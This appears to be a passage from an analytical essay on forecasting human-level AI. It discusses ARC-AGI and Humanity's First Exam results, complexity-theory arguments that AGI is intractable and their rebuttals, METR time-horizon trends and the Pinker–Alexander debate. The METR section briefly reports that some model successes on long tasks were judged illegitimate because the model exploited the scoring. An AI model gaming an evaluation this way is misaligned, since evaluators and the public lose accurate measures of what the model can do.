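| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024), since saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | saturated by early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | below 1% (every leading model) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The competition score for the second version comes from ARC Prize, and the news site The Decoder reported the state of all three versions when the third came out.

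Chollet called the o3 result a surprising and important jump and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. But after another year of progress, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, still concluded that the models' reasoning was tied to what their training had covered. On this view, a model could solve new puzzles only if they were of a familiar type.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presented a version meant to get around this, in which the grids became games without instructions. The designers left out the cultural knowledge that a model would usually rely on, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains. Every leading model scored below 1%, which the designers took as a sign of how far machines were from human adaptability.

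Six months later that sign was gone. ARC Prize had also expected that even a machine that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person, because people learn from less experience. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Astra could keep its reasoning between moves, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

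Astra wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and what to do next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to get through a maze, added others for fighting and for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Lake and colleagues had called this kind of model-building the hallmark of human learning and contrasted it with the pattern recognition that networks did.

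A sceptic might give little weight to one benchmark, especially one made of closed, rule-bound games. Laboratories can also have a model practise on thousands of similar games, so the hidden ones may have been less unfamiliar to Astra than they looked. Still, the puzzles' designers had seen models beat two earlier versions and were trying hard to close the loopholes. The first version lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third lasted half a year.

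### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, measured how often models fail at easy questions rather than looking for the hardest question they can answer. One question requires the model to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Another requires it to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

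The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. Each group is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong in May or June, and that reviewers judged simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to fail. The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to get all four variants in a group right across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 86%.

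Some of the drop from 97% to 86% is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, and repeated attempts would lower that further. The 86% therefore reflects how a 3% error rate adds up over a job with many steps, which is what Marcus means by unreliability, rather than an additional weakness. The proper comparison is with a person's score under the same rule, not with 100%.

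Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main types as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions, so a question with a picture was about twice as likely to go wrong as one without. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Moravec would have expected this, since thinking longer about the mugs won't help much if the problem lies in seeing them.

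But it may not last. The questions came from the failures of models released earlier in the year, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says leading models made significant progress on them within six months.

### Two readings of a passed test

Forecasters see no barrier to human-level AI in this record. Psychologists and their allies named the abilities that machines lacked and chose the tests themselves, and machines passed them, usually within a few years. Sceptics answer that a test measures an ability only indirectly. They argue that if a machine can pass by some other means, its success is little evidence that it has the ability and no evidence that it will pass the next test.

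Mitchell's position is now close to the sceptics'. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that nobody has adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She wants to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because these researchers can't assume that their subjects think as adults do.

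The podcast also brings up Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that could supposedly do mathematics. He tapped out answers with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed in his ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle by having people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know. Hans then failed, because he had been watching for tiny changes in the questioner's posture as his taps reached the right number.

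Pfungst's method worked because the two explanations of Hans's success predicted different results once he removed the cue. This let him test the claim that Hans had passed by other means. Sceptics who make the same claim about AI should say which other means they suspect and where those means would fail. WinoGrande did this for word associations, and ARC-AGI-3 did it for cultural knowledge. Machines did poorly on both tests at first, but later models, unlike Hans, largely recovered.

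A more demanding test would check whether models can use the same knowledge in several kinds of task. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the facts about what fits inside what are the same whether one is interpreting a sentence about a suitcase, following a video of someone packing, planning how to load a container or programming a robot to do it. Researchers could write new problems of all four kinds, keep them private, and give them to people and to successive models. If models have the general ability, their scores on all four should rise together, and changing the objects should make little difference. If they use a separate trick for each kind of task, success at one will be a poor predictor of success at the others, and models will again score near the bottom when they first try a new kind.

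In the robot trial, models that can explain why a shirt fits in a washing machine couldn't put one there, but they failed mainly at grasping, which depends on fingers and controls. The trial therefore isn't a clear first result against the machines. A fair version would have to separate knowing where the shirt goes from being able to pick it up.

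## The claim that human-level AI is computationally intractable

The psychologists' tests could show only what machines couldn't do yet. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues offered a mathematical proof instead. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, which implies that some program behaves like a person. But they claim that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and that any system built in the next few decades is therefore at best a "decoy", something that looks like a human mind but isn't.

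### The engineer's problem

The argument is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one. Ingenia has error-free, unbiased data that pair situations with things people do in them. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

In symbols, a situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The distribution *D* sets how often each pair of situation and behaviour comes up. Ingenia gets samples from *D* and a size limit *K*, and has to find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* such that, for a random situation from *D*,

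Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. For example, if people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, the fraction is 1%.

The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which *A* has to beat chance. It can be tiny, but it must be *non-negligible*, which means that as *n* grows it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, 1/*n*² qualifies, but 1/2ⁿ shrinks too fast. At *n* = 100, the first is one in ten thousand and the second is less than one in 10³⁰. Ingenia, too, only has to succeed with some non-negligible probability.

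Van Rooij and colleagues use the name *AI-by-Learning* for the task of taking samples of human behaviour and finding a program of limited length that does noticeably better than guessing. They deliberately set the standard low, reasoning that if even this is too hard, building a human-level machine from real data must be harder.

### The proof

A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish *n*³ steps in a millisecond but would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps.

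For many problems, a solution is easy to check but seems hard to find. Sudoku is one example (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Computer scientists call the class of problems with easily checked solutions *NP*. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In this section, "intractable" means NP-hard.

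The proof is a *reduction*. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces strings of *n* digits, each string labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara, a theoretical computer scientist, proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard.

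Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Ingenia could run it on the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh strings. Ingenia would repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat chance, the labels must be predictable. If it didn't, they almost certainly aren't, because the method would have found a good program if one existed. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the *Ingenia theorem*.

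### From the theorem to decoys

Because real laboratories produce their systems in months, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that these systems can't have solved AI-by-Learning and must go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They say that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language or reasoning, since each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could make and assemble the pieces quickly, they could make the whole quickly, which would contradict the theorem.

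The low standard makes this conclusion hard to believe. Under the theorem, a system fails only if it does no better than chance, or only negligibly better. A program that chose its words at random would produce gibberish, while judges in the 2025 Turing test usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger Gyges reports that van Rooij and colleagues count about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation, and replies that nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would produce. A phone's autocorrect also faces too many possibilities to check one by one, and it does much better than chance.

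Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, so it allows for success in simple situations. But it doesn't establish how large *n* must be before machines start to fail, and that size could be larger than anything a person ever deals with. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more generally that complexity theory is mainly about fully general solutions in the limit, so it doesn't establish practical bounds on AI or on people.

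In a later paper, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not on all tasks. That fits the evidence better, but they don't say how to tell in advance which tasks are well-circumscribed.

### Hard in general, easy in practice

An NP-hard problem can still be easy in every case that arises in practice. Suppose a host is choosing guests from 30 people and has to follow some rules about who comes. There are 2³⁰ possible guest lists, more than a billion, and each extra person doubles the number. If the rules can involve three people at a time, such as "Ann, Ben or Cleo must come", finding a list that satisfies every rule is NP-hard.

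Now suppose that each rule involves only two people:

- Ann or Ben must come.
- Ben and Cleo can't both come.
- Cleo or Dan must come.
- Dan and Ann can't both come.

The host tries inviting Ann. Dan then has to stay away, so Cleo has to come, which means Ben has to stay away. This satisfies all four rules. If inviting Ann had led to a contradiction, the host would have tried leaving her out, and if that had failed too, no list would have worked. Because each choice forces the next, the host needs at most two tries per person, or 60 for the whole list, instead of a billion.

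A host whose rules were all of this simple kind would be wrong to give up just because choosing guests is NP-hard. NP-hardness is a worst-case claim that no fast method handles every possible set of rules, so a particular set may still be easy.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto thinks that van Rooij and colleagues made the same mistake as this host would. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that they use *D* for two different things. When they introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution that a fast program can generate. The proof needs this wider meaning because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance could follow any such distribution. But a learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on those strings. Such a method wouldn't help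 solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's result.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by substituting other tasks. The mathematics would be the same if *D* stood for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would also be the same if the task were to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial to learn. A proof that applies equally to these tasks can't show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

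Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Some distributions are unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast learner can learn some of the distributions that a fast program can generate. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s.

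This objection seems to invalidate the claimed proof that human-level AI is intractable. It doesn't show that human behaviour can be learned, and Guerzhoy doesn't say it does.

### Could the proof be repaired?

According to Guerzhoy, a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", since nobody can prove anything about the distribution of human behaviour without first specifying it. It would also have to rule out every *inductive bias*, or built-in leaning toward some patterns over others, that might suit human behaviour. No system learns everything well, but one with the right bias can learn a particular kind of thing quickly. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited natural images.

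A defender might also argue that perhaps some human behaviour is as arbitrary as any algorithm, since people can follow instructions. For example, someone could scramble messages with a secret key, using pen and paper, and no machine could learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out any algorithm, because their working memory is small. The task might also become learnable if the data included their written working. Without the key in the data, the task would be impossible, but another person couldn't predict the results either, so human-level AI wouldn't need to.

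Van Rooij has pointed out that the proof covers only distributions a fast program can generate, not all distributions. Guerzhoy answers that these still include endless strings of gibberish that no person would ever produce. In their later paper, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without addressing his objection. A 2024 report on one of van Rooij's talks in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch online journal, states more carefully that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

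*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the Ingenia theorem, has since published Guerzhoy's objection to it, according to the references in his 2026 workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. In that paper, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptics' arguments by the kind of limit they imply. Some imply that no computer could do the task, and others that it would take too long or that the network couldn't represent the solution. He found that a surprising number, once stated precisely, come down to the claim that a language model can't *learn* the task from a feasible amount of data. The Ingenia theorem is his clearest example. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, because that made it possible to find the flaw.

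*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) sets out a comparable argument about mathematics, which assumes that complexity theory accurately measures how hard it is to discover proofs. Searching for proofs is in general at least as hard as any problem in NP, but AI systems have since proved famous conjectures. The hardness result still holds, but it concerns the worst cases, and the conjectures that interest mathematicians are apparently not among them.

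*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the complexity theory blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that a fast method for NP problems would bring, while codes remain unbreakable. Cryptographers design codes to be hard to break, whereas people mostly try to make their language and behaviour easy for others to follow, and children have to be able to learn them.

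### Evolution and children

If the argument were sound, it might seem to rule out human beings as well, because a child also learns to behave like a person from samples of other people's behaviour, and from far fewer samples than a language model gets.

Van Rooij and colleagues partly answer this by separating *running* a human-like program from *finding* one. They say their result holds even if everything the human mind does is tractable. This distinction explains how a fully developed mind can work quickly, but a child's mind is still developing, and learning is one of the things it does. Van Rooij is also a leading proponent of the *tractable cognition thesis*. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes this as the view that people have only mental capacities that can work in a realistic amount of time with limited resources. If learning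 from other people is such a capacity, then some tractable process gets from samples of human behaviour to a mind that behaves like a human one.

The obvious reply is that children start with the right leanings because evolution has shaped their brains. This seems true, but anyone who gives this reply accepts Guerzhoy's point that a learner with suitable leanings can succeed at a task that is intractable in general. The hard part would then be finding those leanings, which evolution did without understanding the problem.

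Guerzhoy points out that evolution on Earth, a physical process, produced creatures that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem for any physical process, then either NP problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks that anyone forced to choose should prefer the first option, since at least some computer scientists believe it. Gyges compares the Ingenia argument to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Evolution didn't have to find each protein from scratch. The proteins that people use to see red and green, for instance, are about 96% alike, so one could develop from the other in small steps.

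Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that evolution faced a different problem, because it had no target to match, whereas Ingenia has to match human behaviour. But the forecasters are predicting a machine that performs as well as people do, which doesn't require it to behave as they do. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov without choosing its moves as he did.

Evolution's success counts against the claim that human-level intelligence is out of reach for any feasible search, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* warns against a similar inference about proteins, that there must be a simple rule for how they fold because evolution found ones that fold reliably. Evolution also had billions of years and a planet full of organisms to work with, so its success doesn't show that engineers can reach human-level intelligence in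 decades.

Van Rooij and her co-authors do apply their reasoning to one group of people, scientists. In *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij analysed the task of inferring from someone's behaviour which mental processes could have produced it. Van Rooij and Guest now say that generating theories of the mind is provably intractable. They accept that cognitive scientists, themselves included, therefore have no efficient and reliable procedure and can only propose theories, many of them badly wrong, and slowly find out where they fail. But if people can make progress on an intractable problem by guessing and correcting their mistakes, intractability alone doesn't show that engineers can't do the same.

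### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also give a mathematical argument, but they don't prove a theorem. Their argument, as reconstructed in Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a *complex system*, and they argue that no mathematical model can predict such systems well enough, so human-level AI is impossible.

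Landgrebe and Smith give technical reasons for the claim about models. The behaviour of a complex system can depend on its whole history, not just its last step or two, and averaging over many observations loses information that matters. They see the same difficulty in the world a machine would have to act in, including human conversation, which changes from moment to moment with the speakers' intentions. They write that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation.

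Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They may have shown that nobody *knows* how to model complex systems with current mathematics. To show that nobody ever could, they would need something like Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which established that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They cite Turing's result as an example of the impossibility they mean, but offer no comparable proof. When they consider whether someone might discover a new kind of mathematics, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought it impossible.

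Rapaport also denies that a machine would need a perfect model. People deal with the same complicated world using very incomplete knowledge, though they misunderstand puns and sometimes respond badly in emergencies. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks the sensible standard is fewer serious accidents than human drivers have. He adds that human intelligence varies, and a machine only has to fall within the human range, without copying any particular brain. He compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

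The reply about perfection matters more because it would hold even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about the mathematics. Weather is also a complex system, and forecasts are useful without being exact. Rapaport expected that statistical learning would have to be combined with other methods, such as hand-written common sense. But in 2023 he observed that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately over whole conversations, even if it understood nothing. Landgrebe and Smith had said nobody could collect the data for that task.

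### What this means for dates

Neither argument gives a forecaster a reason to move a date from, say, 2030 to 2060. Nobody has yet shown that the Ingenia theorem applies to human behaviour, and if it doesn't, it has no bearing on the date. If it did apply, the wait would extend far beyond 2060. Van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

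Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they object to people who call AGI *inevitable*. They argue that guaranteeing AGI would require a method that provably finds a human-like program in a realistic time, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy agrees that no such proof exists. But a forecast is a judgement of what is likely, and engineers regularly build things without proof that they will succeed.

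A complexity argument could change forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive if it came with measurements. Researchers could track how much more data and computing a system needs to keep the same error rate as conversations or tasks get longer. If each additional hour of work multiplied those requirements by ten, and better methods didn't reduce that factor, forecasts of human-level AI within a few years would look very doubtful. If the requirements grew roughly in proportion to the length of the task, the worst case would matter little in practice.

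Landgrebe and Smith's evidence concerns the mathematics available when they wrote, so it does not establish their claim that human-level AI will never be achieved. At most, it is a reason to expect existing methods to stall at some point, and they put that point too early for conversation.

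## The case for human-level AI soon, and whether intelligence has one scale

Much of the forecasters' case for early dates rests on measurements of how well AI performs on longer and longer tasks. Models have become more capable for years as developers gave them more computing power and data. Nobody has found a reason why this should stop short of human level, and developers have overcome most of the obstacles that sceptics named. Forecasters therefore expect the improvement to continue.

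Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes this remark to criticise it. Under Altman's formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in resources, so a forecast based on the formula depends partly on the supply of money and chips.

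Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, accepted in an open letter in the autumn of 2026 that improvement will level off eventually. But he wrote that "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human level. One of his earlier predictions is a good example of an obstacle that was overcome. In 2022 he predicted that larger models would manage sums like Gary Marcus's one about trophies on a table, and GPT-4 did.

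AI could still be close to an unknown ceiling, since growth can slow before anyone understands why. But progress would need some special reason to stop at the human level. The most natural reason is that models learn from what people have written, but reinforcement learning has weakened that argument by rewarding methods nobody wrote down. Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The obstacles AI has already overcome are weaker evidence about those that remain, such as loading a dishwasher.

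### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long a human expert needs for each. A model then attempts them. It usually completes the short ones and fails the long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

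*P*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*h*)^*b*)

where *L* is the time the task takes a person, *P* is the model's chance of success, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the same as the logistic regression on the logarithm of human time in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. When *L* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, and METR calls *h* the model's *time horizon*. A model with a 12-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes an expert 12 hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

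A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and 92% on one-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time on one-hour tasks, it would need a 99-hour horizon.

METR found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, the horizon after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

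where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in months. For example, a forecaster might ask when models with a one-hour horizon will reach a month of work, or about 167 hours. Seven doublings give 128 hours and eight give 256, so it takes about 7.4. At seven months each, that is 52 months. With a doubling time of four months it is only 30.

The doubling time has in fact shortened. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. But in Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the 95% interval for that figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The date at which models reach a month of work depends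 heavily on where in that range the true value lies:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 129 days each | Wait at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 21 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 16 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 6 months | 9 months |

Counting from February 2026, the dates run from the summer of 2026 to the end of 2028. Though wide for the near future, that range is narrow compared with the decades that once separated forecasters from sceptics. Even a large error in the starting point shifts the dates less than one might expect, because each doubling makes up for a factor of two.

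The interval is so wide because the test has nearly run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest (METR 2026). It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of successes on the longest tasks illegitimate, for instance because the model had exploited the scoring. As of October 2026, METR's page listed several newer models, including GPT-5.5, without a horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

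None of this means the estimates are too high. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, which was more than the long-run trend implied. A few weeks later Opus 4.6 had reached half that, and she decided her forecast had been much too conservative.

### From test tasks to real work

A more serious problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR needs tasks that a program can score, and these tend to have clear instructions and a clear finish. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the charts misleading. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on their own use of AI. Real work was messier, and the tasks AI could handle were much shorter. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly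 from June to October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend had predicted.

OpenAI's figures on human help support the same conclusion. People helped with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed, so the agents' success rate without help must have been below 50%, even though the much older Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon on METR's tests. OpenAI and METR estimate task hours differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a forecaster who wants to know when AI can do a job should probably put more weight on data from jobs than on test results.

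A constant discount like this wouldn't change the outcome much. If real tasks were four times harder than METR's, models would reach any given task length two doublings later, which is less than nine months at the recent pace. The slower growth that Naam describes matters more, because it widens the gap every month. But he bases that on about four months of data from one company, and the trend could easily look different after a year.

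There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. METR investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the change. If AI speeds up AI research, a straight extrapolation of past trends will give dates that are too late. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge how long the acceleration can last.

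### Pinker's gadgets

All these trends put ability on a single scale. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks intelligence has no such scale. He gave his reasons in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is smart, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or throw the game, and on whether it plays by professional or college rules. He infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he describes human intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others. He concludes that engineers will build "better and better gadgets", such as translators and self-driving cars, and sees no reason why the best driver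 should also be a good babysitter. He finds most definitions of AGI either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical.

Psychologists do have a single measure of intelligence, called *g*. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor that captures this tendency. Pinker accepts it as a measure but not as a mechanism, and compares it to horsepower, which is meaningful but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is a good one, but it supports the forecasters' case, because an engineer in 1920 could have extrapolated the horsepower of cars quite well without knowing how the engines of 1940 would work.

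Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, and offered an example instead. A program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster, would find special relativity within hours if given the physics of 1904. If similar copies of other great thinkers worked with it, most people would call the result superintelligent, even without an exact definition of the word. For Aaronson, the remaining question was whether engineers could build it.

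Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", such as politics, where Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity. Pinker also argued that extra speed is of little use in searching an exponentially large space of theories, and that science has to wait for experiments. Aaronson seems right in his answer to the search argument, which was that the imagined machine already has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts as well as extra speed. The argument about experiments is stronger, since a faster physicist still has to wait for the particle accelerator. But waiting for experiments would slow discovery after human-level AI arrives more than it would delay the arrival itself, and the argument doesn't apply to mathematics.

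Neither gave a date. Aaronson said that one could accept his example and still think such a machine was thousands of years away.

### The letters of 2026

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI's dangers. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He repeated that forecasters of doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and smart people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander and Pinker mainly disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, but Pinker's objection to this view of intelligence also bears directly on forecasts of human-level AI.

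Alexander replied that his argument needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He thinks intelligence is like size, in that close comparisons are unclear but extreme ones are not. A cruise ship, for example, is obviously bigger than a person. He cited a 2017 parody that "proves" no machine can be larger than a person. It argues that size has many dimensions, since a snake is long but not tall, and that no object is therefore simply bigger than another.

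He also cited evidence from animals and AI. Researchers have found a *g*-like factor in rats and something similar in primates and birds. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on any given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. You can therefore use a model's overall level to predict most of how its score on a particular test will differ from other models' scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which similarly sums up a model's results in one number.

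Results with robots also support Alexander. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it never trained for, and that in one simulated test it beat most systems built for the purpose. Mowshowitz quotes this in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If a model's abilities were separate from one another, making it better at writing and programming shouldn't have made it better at controlling robots than most systems designed to do so.

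### What one factor can show

The 80% figure supports the forecasters less than it seems to, because it comes from comparing models with one another, not with people. Suppose, for example, that the first model scores 20 on a mathematics test and 5 on a housework test, and each new generation gains 10 points on both. One factor then explains all the variance between models. Now suppose a person scores 50 in mathematics and 95 in housework. Models match the person in mathematics after three generations, but in housework only after nine.

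In this example, Alexander is right that models have a single scale, but "human level" isn't a single point on it, as Pinker argues. Real comparisons between species show a similar pattern. Herrmann and colleagues found that toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but toddlers did far better on social ones. Both species are smarter than mice, but we can't infer from that which tasks a chimpanzee will do as well as a child.

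Alexander anticipates this objection, which he calls "spikiness". He says that if models keep improving, they will eventually pass people even at the things models are relatively bad at. That follows if every ability keeps improving, in which case uneven abilities don't prevent human-level AI. But the date then depends on the last ability to reach human level, which the average trend may predict poorly. A forecaster would need a separate trend for the tasks models do worst.

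Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

Researchers also disagree about what produces the common factor. *Unsocial Intelligence*, discussed below, repeats an old criticism of *g*, that a shared cause is only one of several explanations for scores that rise together. AI models' scores may rise together because developers give each new generation more computing power and more examples of every kind of task. That explanation is compatible with the many separate mechanisms Pinker supposes. For a forecast, it doesn't matter which explanation is true as long as developers keep improving everything at once. It would matter if they ran out of examples for one kind of task, because then only a general ability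 would carry over to that task.

### Pinker's concessions

In 2022 Pinker wrote that language models had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. In the same essay he doubted that bigger models would stop making the blunders Marcus had found, and observed that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use its successors for both. In 2023, according to Alexander, Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker admitted in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

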